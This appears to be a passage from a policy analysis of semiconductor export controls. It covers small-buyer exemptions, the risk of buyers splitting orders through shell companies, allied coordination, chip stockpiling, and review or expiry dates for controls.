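BIS has written two kinds of exemption that could limit civilian harm. One covers gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centres. Sellers using it need a written purchase order even when they don't have to notify BIS, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). The other is the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small buyers. It would have gone further, but BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how the allowance would have worked.

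Buyers can abuse an exception for small orders by splitting up larger ones. They could once get around the chip limits in a similar way, by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). Under the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, ten shell companies could have collected 17,000 a year. With a limit of 64, enough for a university's cluster, collecting the same total would take 266 shell companies, which would be much harder to hide. A low limit would therefore protect most laboratories and clinics at little risk.

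#### Allies and stockpiles

Allies usually coordinate by matching their controls. According to Mondaq, the American tool rules of October 2023 aimed at parity with the Japanese and Dutch ones and made licences easier to get where foreign firms compete. Matching controls spreads lost sales more fairly, but it can make a shortage worse because buyers can no longer turn to an ally's supplier. Coordination reduces civilian harm only if the governments also plan replacement supply. American and Dutch officials had discussed Nexperia for months before October 2025, yet carmakers had no replacement ready when China stopped exports of its chips.

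Governments also have an incentive to join an agreement late or interpret its rules loosely, because this wins sales for their own companies. American toolmakers say this happened with servicing. A powerful partner can also call an order "coordination", which is the Dutch complaint about the MATCH Act.

Cheap parts are easy to stockpile. In the example, $240,000 of extra parts would cover the whole shortfall. Carmakers can't know which part will run short, but the same reserve for each of 1,000 parts would cost $240 million, or about $46 for each car they build in a year. Accelerators are much harder to stockpile because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and lose value quickly.

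Stocks of chips protected Toyota from the 2021 shortage, but only for a time. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it had suppliers keep two to six months of chips, and in early 2021 it kept building cars while rivals closed plants. By September that year the shortage had outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned output for the month by about 40 percent. No joint scheme for chip stocks exists. The nearest model is in oil, where members of the International Energy Agency must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. They released some of these together in 2022.

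When many companies stockpile at once, their orders can cause the shortage they fear. A government can reduce that risk by asking companies to build stocks slowly while supply is plentiful. The target country can also stockpile, as China has done with chipmaking machines, and so delay the effect of a control by years.

#### Review dates

A review date limits how long a mistake lasts only if officials review the rule. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, it said it would use the time to evaluate the interests at stake. As the year ended, it extended the suspension by two months and published no evaluation. Companies could not see the new date until 5 November, four days before the original suspension expired.

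Renewal can also become automatic. Under the previous export control law, controls imposed for foreign policy reasons lapsed each year unless the president extended them, and presidents routinely did for decades. An expiry date also gives both sides something to bargain over, as with the January deadlines in the truce between Washington and Beijing, and a target that expects a control to end can wait. Congress could make the review harder to skip by letting a control lapse unless BIS first publishes the five figures for the civilian goods the control affects, leaving out individual companies' stocks.
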